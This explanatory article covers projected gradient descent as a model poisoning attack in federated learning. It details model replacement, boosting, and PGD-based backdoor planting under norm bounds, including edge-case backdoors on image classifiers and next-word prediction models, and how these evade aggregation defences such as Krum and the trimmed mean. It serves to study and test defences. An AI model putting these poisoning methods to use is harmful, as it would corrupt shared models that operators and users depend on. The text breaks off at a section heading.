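# Projected gradient descent as a model poisoning attack in federated learning, and how defences are tested against it

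## How federated training works and how an update can poison it

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stays with many separate owners, such as the text people type on their phones or the records that hospitals keep. Each owner trains a copy of the model locally and sends only the changes to a central server, which merges them. *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016) named the method and introduced its standard algorithm. Google's Gboard keyboard uses it to predict the next word, and Apple's Siri uses it to recognise speech (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021, *Back to the Drawing Board*). Because the server has no access to the data, it cannot directly check that a change came from honest training. A malicious participant can therefore send a change of its own design, and projected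 gradient descent (PGD) is one way to keep such a change within the limits a defence enforces.

### One round of training

A model is a long list of numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights to lower a loss, which measures how wrong the model's predictions are. The gradient of the loss points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so ordinary training takes many small steps in the opposite direction.

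In federated learning the server holds the current weights, called the global model, and training proceeds in rounds. The server picks a random group of clients (the phones or organisations taking part) and sends them the global model. Each client runs gradient descent on its own data for a few passes, arrives at slightly different weights, and returns the difference between those weights and the global model. That difference is the client's update. McMahan and colleagues had phones in mind, which may upload at 1 MB per second or less and join only while charging on unmetered wi-fi, so their design gives each client a good deal of work to do between messages. Finally the server combines the updates with an aggregation rule, normally a weighted average:

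wₜ₊₁ = wₜ + η · Σₖ (dₖ / D) · Δₖ

Here wₜ is the global model in round t, Δₖ is the update from client k, dₖ is the number of training examples that client holds, D is the total over the clients in the round, and η is the server's learning rate. With η = 1, the new global model is the average of the clients' models. The server then selects a new group of clients and starts the next round.

Attacks are hard to spot in federated learning for two reasons. First, clients hold different data, such as their own photos or messages, so honest updates vary and an unusual one is not proof of an attack. Second, many systems use secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that shows the server only the combined result. Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018) point out in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* that the server then cannot inspect individual updates, which most defences require.

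### What attackers want and what they can do

In data poisoning, malicious clients alter their training data and then train as instructed. In model poisoning, they send whatever update they like. Model poisoning is stronger because a client can directly send any update that altered data could produce, as well as updates that no data could produce. Shejwalkar and colleagues illustrate this with the function max(x, y). Its gradient with respect to either input is always 0 or 1, so no choice of data will produce a gradient of 50, but a client that writes its own update can put 50 there. However, a model poisoner has to break into the device's software, which limits how many clients it can realistically control.

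Attacks also differ in their aim. An untargeted attack tries to lower the model's accuracy on all inputs. A backdoor attack makes the model wrong on chosen inputs and leaves it accurate elsewhere, for instance by having a keyboard suggest one particular restaurant after the words "my favorite restaurant is". Sun, Kairouz and colleagues give this example in *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* (2019). They consider untargeted attacks easier to detect because overall performance suffers. Shejwalkar and colleagues disagree, because a company whose model reaches 80% accuracy cannot know that it would have reached 85% without the attack. Both have a point, because how easy an untargeted attack is to notice depends on how much accuracy the model loses.

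A claim that a defence or an attack works means little without the threat model, which describes what the attacker can do and see. It should first give the malicious share, the fraction of clients the attacker controls, and say whether this refers to all clients or to those in one round. Sun and colleagues ran 30 clients a round out of 3,383 users. On average, a malicious share of 3.3% then puts one malicious client in each round, and 0.33% puts one in every ten rounds.

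Attacks also differ in how much the attacker is assumed to know. Bagdasaryan and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the server's detection method, following the rule in cryptography that a system's security should not depend on keeping its design secret. Some papers also assume that the attacker sees every honest update. *A Little Is Enough* (Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg, 2019) showed that this is often unnecessary, because if clients' data is similar, the attacker can train honestly on the clients it controls and use the results to estimate the mean and spread of the other clients' updates. It also matters whether the attacker acts once or in many rounds, because further training by honest clients gradually undoes the damage.

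### Rules for combining updates

Suppose from here on that n clients take part in a round and hold equal amounts of data, so that the weighted average becomes the plain average, (Δ₁ + … + Δₙ) / n. In *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) proved that a single malicious client can make this average equal any vector U by sending n·U minus the sum of the other updates. A similar attack works for any fixed weighting in which the attacker's weight is not zero. The literature calls participants that may send anything "Byzantine".

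The simplest defence is a norm bound. The server sets a maximum length τ and, before averaging, replaces each update Δ with Δ / max(1, ‖Δ‖ / τ), where ‖Δ‖ is the Euclidean length. This scales updates longer than τ down to length τ and leaves the rest unchanged. The bound limits how far a client's update can move the model, but the client can still choose the direction.

Other rules work on one weight at a time. The coordinate-wise median takes, for weight j, the middle value of Δ₁ⱼ, …, Δₙⱼ. The trimmed mean discards a fraction β of those values from each end and averages the remaining (1 − 2β)n. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, analysed both and noted that β must be at least as large as the share of malicious clients, so the server needs some idea of that share, whereas the median has no such setting.

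Krum, the rule that Blanchard and colleagues proposed, judges whole updates. For an assumed number f of malicious clients it gives each update the score

s(i) = Σ ‖Δᵢ − Δⱼ‖², summed over the n − f − 2 updates closest to Δᵢ,

and outputs the single update with the lowest score. The restriction to close neighbours is there for a reason. If the score counted all distances, some attackers could send remote values to drag the centre of the group away, and another could sit at the new centre and win. The guarantee requires n > 2f + 2.

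Multi-Krum averages the m updates with the lowest scores, (1/m) Σ Δᵢ, so it discards fewer honest updates than Krum, and practitioners generally prefer it. Blanchard and colleagues left open whether this ranked version is provably robust. Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026) proved that it is nine years later, in *Byzantine Machine Learning*.

The geometric median is the point z that minimises Σₖ ‖z − Δₖ‖. Since the distances are not squared, an update a thousand units away influences the result no more than one nearby, and the result stays within a bounded distance of the honest updates as long as attackers hold less than half the total weight. Pillutla, Kakade and Harchaoui (2019), in *Robust Aggregation for Federated Learning*, approximate the geometric median with a few rounds of secure averaging, so it is an exception to the conflict with secure aggregation. They apply it to the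 clients' models instead of the clients' updates, but the two differ only by the global model all clients started from.

### Ten clients and one weight

In a model with a single weight, eight honest clients might send updates of 0.6, 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and 1.4, which average 1.0. If two attackers each send −100, the average of all ten updates falls to −19.2, and the model moves far in the wrong direction.

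The trimmed mean drops two values at each end, which removes both attackers' values and the honest 1.2 and 1.4. The remaining six average 0.9. The result is the same whether the attackers send −100, −1,000,000 or 0.5, because any value below 0.6 leaves the same six. The table adds the other rules and the case where the attackers send 0.6, which an honest client also sent. Its last column gives the accuracy that Shejwalkar and colleagues report for each rule on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, with 1,000 clients, heterogeneous data and no attackers.

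| Rule | Attackers send −100 | Attackers send 0.6 | Accuracy without attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | −19.2 | 0.92 | 86.6% |
| Norm bound, τ = 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.92 | 86.6% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 0.95 | 0.95 | 84.2% |
| Trimmed mean, two from each end | 0.9 | 0.9 | 86.6% |
| Krum, f = 2 | 0.9 or 1.1 (tie) | 0.8 | 46.9% |
| Multi-Krum, f = 2, m = 8 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 86.2% |
| Geometric median (here equal to the median) | 0.95 | 0.95 | 84.6% |

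Krum and Multi-Krum do worse when the attackers submit 0.6 than when they submit −100. At −100, each attacker has a Krum score of about 51,000, against 0.25 for the best honest update, so neither attacker has any chance of selection. At 0.6, the attackers add values near the lowest honest updates, so 0.8 now has the closest neighbours and Krum picks it. Multi-Krum keeps at least one attacker's update and discards the honest update of 1.4. The accuracy column also shows that, with heterogeneous data, Krum loses almost half the accuracy even without attackers, because it follows only one client per round.

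The results for −100 also require that there be no more than two attackers. If a tenth of a very large population of clients is malicious and the server draws ten at random, about 7% of rounds will include three or more attackers. With three attackers, one −100 remains after trimming, and the trimmed mean is about −16.

### Weak attacks, and what passing them proves

Many papers test their defence against attackers who do not adapt to it. The crudest attackers send random noise drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance σ². *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* (2026) explains that this does the most damage late in training, when honest updates are closer together. In sign flipping, the attacker computes its honest update Δ and sends −λΔ for some positive λ. *An Experimental Study of Byzantine-Robust Aggregation Schemes in Federated Learning* (2023)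 treats this as gradient ascent, which trains the model to increase the loss, and notes that it requires no knowledge of other clients. Label flipping is a form of data poisoning. With L classes numbered from 0, the attacker changes each label l to L − 1 − l, so for handwritten digits the label 0 becomes 9 and 1 becomes 8.

These attacks can reduce a model's accuracy when the server averages updates without a defence. Yin and colleagues trained a simple digit classifier on 40 machines, two of them with flipped labels, and accuracy fell from 88.0% to 76.8%. Replacing the average with the median gave 87.2%, and the trimmed mean gave 86.9%. With a small neural network and one bad machine in ten, accuracy under averaging fell from 94.3% to 77.3%, while the median reached 87.4% and the trimmed mean 90.7%. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a benchmark of 15 attacks and 17 defences, likewise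 describe noise and sign flipping as low-effort attacks that Krum, Multi-Krum, the median and the geometric median handle well. Yet *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (2022) still listed sign flipping and label flipping among its four "state-of-the-art" attacks.

Passing such tests is weak evidence, because a robust rule discards or shrinks whatever lies far from the rest, and a competent attacker stays close to the rest. Baruch and colleagues observed that earlier attacks and defences assumed that an attacker must make large changes to do harm. Their attackers, who controlled 20% of the clients, shifted many weights slightly, within the natural spread of honest values, and cut the accuracy of a CIFAR-10 model by 50%. A shift of 0.1 in one weight, as in the example above, would not matter much, but a real model has millions of weights, and the attacker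 can choose the direction of the shift in each of them in every round.

The shift can reverse the direction of training. *Fall of Empires* (2019) gives a case with three honest values, −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, whose mean is 0.1. Two attackers send −4 and −2, and the median of the five is −0.1, so the model moves in the opposite direction. Any two values below −0.1 would have had the same effect. This is possible because the honest values are spread out widely compared with their mean. That tends to happen near a good solution even without an attack, because the average gradient shrinks towards zero while the differences between clients remain. Blanchard and colleagues acknowledged this problem for Krum in 2017, writing that malicious clients can use the noise in honest updates to bias the server's choice when the gradient is small compared with that noise.

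### Model replacement and boosting

Backdoor attackers face a different obstacle, which is dilution. A client that trains on mislabelled images and sends the resulting update contributes only a small part of the average, and the other clients soon wash it out. Bagdasaryan and colleagues solved this with a method they call model replacement. In their notation the server adds η/N times the sum of the updates to the global model, where N is the number of all participants. The attacker first trains a model X that does the ordinary task well and also contains the backdoor. It wants the next global model to be X. Near the end of training the honest updates roughly cancel out, so it can treat their sum as zero and send

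Δ = (N / η) · (X − wₜ).

The server multiplies this update by η/N, which leaves X − wₜ, the step from the current model to the attacker's model X. Scaling up an update to offset the averaging is called boosting. An attacker who does not know N or η can increase the factor each round and check how well the backdoor works.

In the main experiment, 100 clients trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10, ten of them in each round, and the boosting factor was 100. The attacker wanted the model to label cars as birds if they were green, had racing stripes or were in front of a striped wall. One malicious client in one round raised accuracy on the backdoor to almost 100%, with no loss on the main task. Poisoned data without boosting failed to plant the backdoor in a single round. The boosted backdoor faded afterwards, faster for green cars than for striped walls, probably because green cars resemble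 the honest clients' images more closely. The set-up favoured the attacker, since no honest client had images with the chosen feature. On a word-prediction task with about 80,000 participants, eight compromised clients reached 50% backdoor accuracy, while data poisoning needed 400.

In *Analyzing Federated Learning through an Adversarial Lens*, Bhagoji, Chakraborty and colleagues (2018) multiplied a malicious update by ten, the number of clients, to make a clothing classifier label one chosen image of a sandal as a sneaker. After three rounds, the global model made this error with high confidence. They also found that a server that can examine individual updates could detect this plain version of the attack, either by testing each update on held-out data or by comparing its statistics with those of the other updates.

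A boosted update is easiest to detect by its length. An update boosted by a factor of 100 is 100 times as long as the change the attacker wants to make, and a server that enforces a norm bound scales it down to the maximum length allowed. An attacker who knows the bound has to search for the most damaging update within it, usually with PGD.

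## Why projected gradient descent is called the strongest first-order attack

PGD got its reputation from research on a different attack, in which the attacker alters the inputs to a trained model. For example, changing a photograph's pixels too slightly for a person to notice can make an image classifier mislabel it. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), Mądry, Makelov and colleagues presented PGD as "the strongest attack utilizing the local first order information about the network". A first-order attack uses only the values and gradients of a loss, not second derivatives or exhaustive search. Other researchers later applied PGD to federated learning, where the evidence for this claim only partly applies.

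### The original argument

Mądry and colleagues treated attack and defence as two halves of one optimisation problem. Let w be the model's weights, x an input with correct label y, L the loss, and S the set of changes the attacker may make to the input. A robust model is a solution of

min over w of E[ max over δ in S of L(w, x + δ, y) ]

where E is the average over the data. The inner maximisation is the attack, a search for the allowed change δ that makes the model most wrong about x. The outer minimisation is the defence, which chooses weights for which even the worst change does little harm. In their main experiments each pixel could change by at most ε.

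An older attack, the fast gradient sign method, solves the inner problem in one step. It computes the gradient at the original image and moves every pixel by the full ε in whichever direction raises the loss. If the loss were linear, no allowed change could do more damage. In a real network the gradient changes as the image changes, so PGD takes smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each one:

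xₛ₊₁ = Π( xₛ + α · sign(∇ₓL(w, xₛ, y)) )

Here α is the step size and Π is the projection, which returns the nearest point in the allowed set. With a limit on each pixel, the projection moves any pixel beyond the limit back to it. With a limit on Euclidean length, it shortens a change that is too long but keeps its direction, just as a server's norm bound shortens an update. The attack is called descent, although it raises the loss L, because raising L is the same as descending on −L.

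PGD's extra steps make it much stronger than the one-step attack. Networks that Mądry and colleagues trained to resist the one-step attack with a large ε had no resistance to PGD.

### The restart experiment

A neural network's loss has many local maxima, and a method that only moves to increase the loss could stop at a poor one. To test this, Mądry and colleagues started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of ten test images, five from MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and five from CIFAR-10. They ran it from each point until the loss stopped rising. For each image, the final losses were close together, with no outliers. The end points were about as far apart as random points in the allowed set, and the loss was lower between them. PGD had found many separate maxima with nearly equal losses, so it made little difference which one a run reached.

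From this they conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would find much better maxima than PGD. If so, a network that resists PGD would also resist every other first-order attack, making PGD a "universal" first-order adversary. They compared this limit on the attacker to cryptography, where designers assume an attacker with limited computing power. They did not prove the conjecture, and they acknowledged that isolated maxima with a much higher loss might exist, but they claimed that gradient methods would struggle to find them. Even 100,000 starts cover very little of the allowed set, since an MNIST image has 784 pixels and just raising or lowering each one gives 2⁷⁸⁴ combinations.

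Their own results also show that a single run of PGD is not the strongest attack available. Their robust digit classifier was 93.2% accurate against one run of 40 steps. A run of 100 steps reduced this to 91.8%, 20 restarts of 40 steps to 90.4%, and 20 restarts of 100 steps to 89.3%. This is compatible with the clustered losses, because the attacker needs only one successful run per image, and a slightly higher loss can decide the outcome for an image near the boundary between two classes. In *Understanding Sensitivity of Differential Attention through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness* (2025), three random starts per image also raised PGD's success rate on vision transformers across all four datasets.

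Another reason the clustering is weaker evidence than it looks is that every run used the same search method. *Diversified Adversarial Attacks based on Conjugate Gradient Method* (2022) reports that PGD-type searches tend to move towards the same local optimum, while a search that combines each gradient with earlier directions explores more widely. If all the runs tend to lead to one kind of local optimum, more runs will not reveal the other kinds.

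Still, the conjecture held up well for the networks it concerned. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) re-examined nine recent defences in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* and found that the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues kept 47% accuracy, close to the 45.8% its designers had measured with 20 steps of PGD. However, *On the Loss Landscape of Adversarial Training* (2020) repeats the claim without its original qualifications, stating that PGD "is believed to be the strongest attack" using first-order information and citing earlier work.

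### From inputs to updates

The poisoning version keeps the procedure and changes what each part stands for.

| Part of the method | Altered inputs | Model poisoning |
|---|---|---|
| What the attacker changes | The pixels of one image | The update Δ, with one number per weight |
| What stays fixed | The trained weights | The attacker's data |
| Allowed set | All images within ε of the original | All models within a set distance of the global model wₜ |
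| Goal | A high loss on that image | A low value of the attacker's own loss |
| What decides success | The model's answer to the altered image | The global model after aggregation |

The attacker's loss, A(w), is low when the model does what the attacker wants. For a backdoor, it is the ordinary training loss on data that includes the mislabelled examples. For an untargeted attack, it is the negative of the ordinary loss. The attacker starts from wₜ and takes gradient steps that lower A. Whenever a step lands outside the ball around wₜ, the attacker moves to the nearest point in the ball.

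### The case in which PGD is optimal

The best update has an exact formula if A is linear near the current model, so that A(wₜ + d) = A(wₜ) + g · d for small d, where g is the gradient of A at wₜ. Suppose that n clients have equal weight, the server's learning rate is 1, and the server clips updates to length τ. One client is malicious and sends Δ, and the honest updates add up to H. The new global model is then wₜ + (H + Δ)/n, and the attacker's loss becomes

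A(wₜ₊₁) = A(wₜ) + (g · H)/n + (g · Δ)/n.

Only the last term depends on the attacker. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, g · Δ can be no lower than −‖g‖‖Δ‖, and the bound on length makes that at least −τ‖g‖. The attacker reaches this minimum with

Δ = −τ · g / ‖g‖.

So the best update has the maximum length τ and points along the negative gradient. It moves the global model by τ/n and lowers the attacker's loss by τ‖g‖/n. With 30 clients and a bound of 3, for example, one attacker can move the model by 0.1 per round. If m malicious clients all send this update, they move it m times as far. The attacker does not need to know H, because when the loss is linear, the honest updates do not affect which Δ is best.

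PGD finds this update. The gradient is the same everywhere, so PGD moves to the edge of the ball and converges to the point furthest along −g. A single gradient step scaled to length τ finds the same update. PGD is therefore optimal in the linear case, but that is no reason to prefer it to the single step, which takes less computation.

The reason appears where the linear formula breaks down. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023), in *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization*, studied how far a model's loss can rise if its weights move by at most a distance ρ. They were interested in why some models generalise well, but this is also the problem of an untargeted attacker under a norm bound, without the other clients. For small ρ the worst rise is ρ times the length of the gradient, as in the derivation above. At a minimum of the loss, where the gradient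 is zero, the worst rise is instead ρ²/2 times the largest curvature in any direction. (They scale each weight's allowed change by the size of the weight, which alters the constants but not the pattern.)

A well-trained global model is close to a minimum of its loss, so the gradient at wₜ is small and gives an untargeted attacker little guidance. After a first step away from the minimum, the gradient is larger, and repeated steps turn towards the direction of greatest curvature. This gives PGD its advantage over a single-step attack. A backdoor attacker has a steep gradient to follow from the start, because the model does not yet make the desired mistake.

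### Why the title does not carry over

The restart experiment by Mądry and colleagues varied the pixels of ten images with the weights fixed, so it does not show that the final losses would also cluster when a poisoner varies millions of weights. Andriushchenko and colleagues found that their search over weights typically converged within 20 steps, which is encouraging, but a search can converge quickly to a mediocre solution.

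A theorem in *Attack of the Tails* (2020), by Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues, connects attacks on a network's inputs to attacks on its weights. If small changes to certain inputs can fool a network, then, under a condition on its internal activations, changing the weights of one layer can make the network give the same wrong answers to the unaltered inputs. The size of the weight change is at most a constant times the size of the input changes. The theorem proves that such a backdoor exists, but not that PGD will find the most effective one.

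A second difficulty is that the attacker computes gradients on its own copy of the model, but the attack has to work on the global model. Suppose the model has one weight, currently 0, and the attacker wants it to be 0.3, so A(w) = (w − 0.3)². Ten clients take part, and the norm bound is 3. If the attacker minimises A on its own copy, it stops at 0.3 and sends that as its update. When the honest updates cancel out, averaging shrinks this to 0.03, and the best update is 3. But if the honest updates add up to 1, sending 3 moves the weight to 0.4, while sending 2 moves it to 0.3. Outside the linear case, the best update depends on what the other clients send.

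Sun and colleagues, who brought PGD to federated learning in 2019, accounted for averaging by searching a smaller ball and boosting the result. When clients have equal weights, the ball has radius τ/n and the boosting factor is n, so the attacker evaluates the models that the global model could become if the honest updates cancelled out. They cautioned that this "may not be the best possible attack in a single round" and suggested that an attacker might construct the worst allowed update directly, without boosting. They also expected an attacker who can act in several rounds to have better strategies.

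Shejwalkar and colleagues define the attacker's goal directly in terms of the aggregate, as finding the update that maximises the distance between the aggregate with the malicious updates and the average of the honest ones. This goal suits an untargeted attack on any aggregation rule, whereas they describe Sun and colleagues' attack as working only against a norm bound. However, distance is an imperfect measure of damage, because two changes of equal length can reduce accuracy by very different amounts.

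### Rules that accept something other than a ball

A norm bound accepts every update up to a certain length, so the accepted updates form a ball. Krum instead accepts an update if it is close enough to the others. In the earlier example of ten clients and one weight, when the two attackers both send the same value v, Krum outputs v only if v lies between 0.9 and 1.1. It would reject an update of 0, the shortest possible, while a norm bound of 1.5 would leave any value from −1.5 to 1.5 unchanged. Against Krum, PGD confined to a ball around the global model therefore searches a set that doesn't match the updates the defence accepts.

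The best length for a malicious update also depends on the defence. Krum does not average updates, so a malicious update that it selects replaces the global model without boosting, as Wang and colleagues point out. Boosting would only make selection less likely. Wang and colleagues had to tune the length limit of their PGD attack carefully to get past the defences they tested. Attackers can also change which updates a defence accepts by colluding. In *SparseFed*, Panda, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2021) examined Bulyan, which discards updates far from the rest. When several attackers send identical updates, the distance between them is zero, and Bulyan fails to remove them.

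An attacker could include the aggregation rule in the loss and follow the gradient through it, but this gradient is often zero. As long as Krum selects an honest client's update, small changes to a malicious update don't affect the output. The same is true of the trimmed mean in the earlier example, where any two values below 0.6 gave the same result. In these cases a first-order attack has no direction to follow, even though a damaging update may be a short distance away. An attacker who tried a range of values would find that update.

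### Attacks that last many rounds

PGD optimises one update at a time, but the best individual updates may not form the best sequence. Suppose an attacker can move the model by τ/n in each of 100 rounds. If all its updates point the same way, their contributions add up to 100τ/n. If each is at right angles to all the others, the total is only 10τ/n, and if each reverses the one before, it is zero. Small early changes can also grow, because later honest updates start from a model that has already shifted. Panda and colleagues give this as the reason why limiting the damage in each round does not limit the final damage.

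Xie, Fang and Gong (2024), in *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency*, measured how often existing attacks undo their own earlier changes to the model. They trained a digit classifier with the trimmed mean as the defence and added one fake client for every five genuine ones. In one of these attacks, the Fang attack, each update is designed to push the global model as far off course as possible in that round. For roughly the first 1,000 rounds, about 10% of the weights in its updates changed sign from one round to the next, and the model's error was high. The share later rose above 40%, the updates cancelled each other out, and the model recovered.

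Their own attack, PoisonedFL, starts by picking a random direction, a plus or a minus for each weight. The fake clients push in that direction every round and shrink their updates when the global model stops moving that way. The attack uses no loss gradient, no information about honest clients and no knowledge of the server's defence. It defeated eight defences and in most cases did more damage than seven earlier attacks, even when those had access to every honest client's model. The earlier attacks that Xie and colleagues describe start from honest updates or a random target model, so the result does not directly show that PoisonedFL beats PGD. It does show that careful optimisation within each round can do less damage than a crude push in a consistent direction. PGD could have the same weakness, since it follows a gradient that changes whenever the global model moves.

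### When PGD fails on inputs

Even when PGD is used to alter inputs, it sometimes fails to find changes that would fool a model, which makes the model look more robust than it is. Athalye and colleagues traced many of these failures to three kinds of what they call obfuscated gradients. Some defences contain operations with no useful derivative, such as rounding. Others add randomness, so a gradient computed for one random draw is wrong for the next. Others run the input through such a long computation that the gradient shrinks to almost nothing or becomes extremely large.

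Athalye and colleagues found that seven of the nine defences they studied depended on one of these effects. They overcame six of them completely and one partially. For operations without a useful derivative, they ran the defence as usual but substituted the derivative of a similar smooth function when computing the gradient. For random defences, they averaged the gradient over many draws, and for long computations, they rewrote the problem in different variables. These attacks show that standard PGD is not the strongest first-order attack. They still follow gradients, so they do not refute the idea that first-order attacks are powerful.

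Athalye and colleagues also listed five warning signs of gradient obfuscation. One is that random guessing finds successful changes where PGD finds none. Other researchers began to treat a defence without these signs as free of the problem, but *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) showed that the signs do not cover every case.

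PGD can also fail against models with no unusual defence. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, attribute this to two common choices, a fixed step size and the cross-entropy loss. Cross-entropy is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the correct class. When that probability is almost 1, the gradient is so small that the computer rounds it to zero. On one published CIFAR-10 model, this happened to nearly every entry of the gradient, and PGD had little effect. Dividing the model's output scores by a constant, which changes none of its decisions, made the attack work again.

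A poisoner who tries to raise the cross-entropy on images that the global model classifies confidently can have the same problem. A backdoor attacker is less likely to have it, because the gradient is large when training towards a label to which the model currently assigns a low probability.

Croce and Hein designed Auto-PGD to adjust the step size during the attack. It begins with large steps and checks its progress at intervals. If fewer than three quarters of recent steps raised the loss, or if the best result has stopped improving, it halves the step size and resumes from the best point so far. With cross-entropy loss, Auto-PGD beat the best of six ordinary PGD variants on 32 of 43 models. The average gain was small, with models keeping 54.0% accuracy against Auto-PGD and 54.8% against the PGD variant that most often did best. Changing the loss mattered more. The same PGD variant reduced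 average accuracy to 50.4% with a loss that compares the score of the correct class with that of the highest-scoring wrong class.

In *WITCHcraft*, Chiang, Geiping and colleagues (2019) found that choosing the step size at random beat classical PGD on MNIST and CIFAR-10 without extra computation. PGD is also sensitive to step size when it perturbs a model's weights, so Andriushchenko and colleagues used Auto-PGD there to avoid tuning the step size for every model.

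Croce and Hein then combined two versions of Auto-PGD with two attacks of other kinds, one of which uses no gradients. They called the combination AutoAttack and ran it on more than 50 models from 35 papers. In all but two cases it found lower accuracy than the original papers had reported, and for 13 models the drop exceeded 10%. They recommended it as a minimum test for new defences and did not claim that it was the strongest possible attack.

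### A baseline

No theorem shows that PGD is the strongest poisoning attack outside the linear case, but it is still a strong baseline and takes little compute. Each step needs one gradient computation, which a client's software already performs during ordinary training. The attacker also needs data that reflects its goal and an estimate of the norm bound, but does not need to see honest clients' updates.

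Researchers who test defences for federated learning often mean other attacks when they refer to the strongest. *PoCQ* (2026), which proposes a defence for training without a central server, uses the phrase "the strongest published attacks" for methods that build a malicious update from all the honest ones in the round. Several of the attacks in *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (2026) also start from honest updates. One adds a small shift to their average, and another copies a single honest client whose data is unusual.

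## Planting a backdoor under a norm bound

Even under a norm bound, an attacker can use PGD to build the longest update allowed in every round it joins. Early studies disagreed on whether this is enough to plant a backdoor. Sun and colleagues found in 2019 that a suitable bound stopped the attack on a digit classifier. A year later, Wang and colleagues planted backdoors despite norm bounds, Krum and several other defences. Later experiments traced most of the disagreement to the inputs each group had tried to make the model misread.

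### Train, project, boost

The attack by Sun and colleagues needs correctly labelled examples as well as examples that the attacker wants the model to misclassify, which carry the attacker's chosen labels. Without the correctly labelled examples, the model would lose accuracy on all other inputs, and the backdoor would be easy to notice.

Let τ be the norm bound and b the boost factor that cancels out the averaging. If the malicious client holds d training examples, all clients in the round together hold D, and the server's learning rate is η, then b = D / (η · d). With 30 clients, equal amounts of data and η = 1, the boost factor is 30. The attacker then works as follows:

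1. Start from the global model wₜ and train for a few passes over both kinds of examples, which gives a model w.
2. If w is further than τ/b from wₜ, pull it back in a straight line until the distance is τ/b.
3. Continue training from that point, pull back again, and repeat several times.
4. Send b · (w − wₜ).

The update is never longer than τ, so clipping leaves it unchanged. Averaging divides it by 30, so the attacker adds exactly w − wₜ to the new global model. Before boosting, the attacker can search within 0.1 of the global model under a bound of 3, within 0.17 under a bound of 5, and within 0.33 under a bound of 10.

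A simpler attacker could train without any limit and then scale the finished update down to norm τ. But if the trained model is 2 units from wₜ and the attacker can move the global model by only 0.1, the global model moves just a twentieth of the way towards the attacker's model, and the backdoor may not work at all there. Projecting during training avoids this because after each projection the attacker keeps searching for a lower loss within the limit.

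In practice, attackers do better if they enforce the limit loosely during training. Wang and colleagues got better results when they projected once every ten steps instead of after every step. *RoFL* (Lycklama, Burkhalter and colleagues, 2021) presents a system for enforcing norm bounds on encrypted updates. Its attack let the model exceed the limit by up to 20% during each pass over the data and applied the exact limit only at the end.

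### A bound that stopped the attack

Sun and colleagues tested the attack on EMNIST, a set of handwritten digits grouped by writer, with about 100 images from each. The attacker wanted the model to classify the 7s of 30 chosen writers, about 300 images, as 1s. Honest clients could hold the same kind of 7s with correct labels, so their training worked against the backdoor. This made the attack harder than in the earlier experiment with striped and green cars, where no honest client had such images.

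The attacker knew the bound and had one client in every round. A bound of 3 stopped the attack with almost no effect on main-task accuracy, but a bound of 5 did not stop it. In most rounds, 90% of honest updates were shorter than 2, so under a bound of 10 a malicious update can be at least five times as long as those updates. Under a bound of 3, the ratio can fall to 1.5, which gives the attacker little more influence than any of the 29 other clients in the round would have with a long update.

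The attack also weakened when malicious clients made up less than 1% of the total and when the attacker targeted more writers. With 50 writers instead of 10, the model has to learn more exceptions to what a 7 looks like, and honest clients hold more examples that correct it.

A norm bound of 5 was too loose to stop the attack alone, but when Sun and colleagues also added a small amount of normally distributed noise to every weight, the backdoor's accuracy fell without much harm to the main task. They borrowed the technique from differential privacy, which uses noise to hide any one person's influence on a model, but added far less noise than a privacy guarantee would require. The exact amount is unclear because 0.025 is given as the variance in the text and as the standard deviation in the plot, which would make the noise about six times smaller. They offered no method for choosing the noise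 or the bound beyond trying values that seemed reasonable.

### Inputs that honest clients rarely see

Wang and colleagues chose targets that honest clients would be unlikely to correct. They call natural but rare inputs edge cases. They define a p-edge-case set as a set of labelled examples in which every input x has probability P(x) ≤ p, for some small p above zero. They exclude p = 0 because inputs that could never occur are easier to detect.

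To estimate how rare an input is, the attacker runs ordinary examples through a trained network and records the values in its second-to-last layer. The attacker then fits a mixture of normal distributions to these values, one for each class, and uses the mixture to compute the probability density of any new input. By this measure, 7s from old Swedish church records are much rarer than the digits in MNIST.

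They built one backdoor for each of five tasks:

| Data | Clients in total | Clients per round | Inputs the attacker chose | Answer the attacker wanted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, small photographs | 200 | 10 | Southwest Airlines planes | Truck |
| EMNIST, handwritten digits | 3,383 | 30 | Sevens from Swedish church records | 1 |
| ImageNet, larger photographs | 1,000 | 10 | People in traditional Cretan costume | A class picked at random |
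| Sentiment140, tweets | 1,948 | 10 | Positive tweets about the film director Yorgos Lanthimos | Negative |
| Reddit, next-word prediction | 80,000 | 100 (10 in an appendix) | Sentences about Athens | An unflattering word |

None of these inputs appear in the standard datasets. The plane images came from 245 photographs found on the web. Some were set aside for testing, and rotating the rest produced 784 training images.

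The experiments covered three versions of the attack: data poisoning with a mixture of edge cases and ordinary examples, PGD, and PGD with boosting. The third version resembles the attack by Sun and colleagues.

The backdoor did not take hold when the attacker's data contained too few edge cases, and the attack on the plane classifier was also weak when the data contained only edge cases. The attack weakened but remained fairly strong when honest clients held correctly labelled copies of half of the edge cases, and it weakened further when they held 90%. Larger networks were easier to backdoor than small ones.

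A reviewer for the machine-learning conference NeurIPS found Wang and colleagues' definition of an edge case loose, because almost any images from outside MNIST would count as rare under it. The reviewer also asked how the idea differed from the earlier backdoor for cars with racing stripes, a backdoor that does fit the definition.

### Getting past five defences

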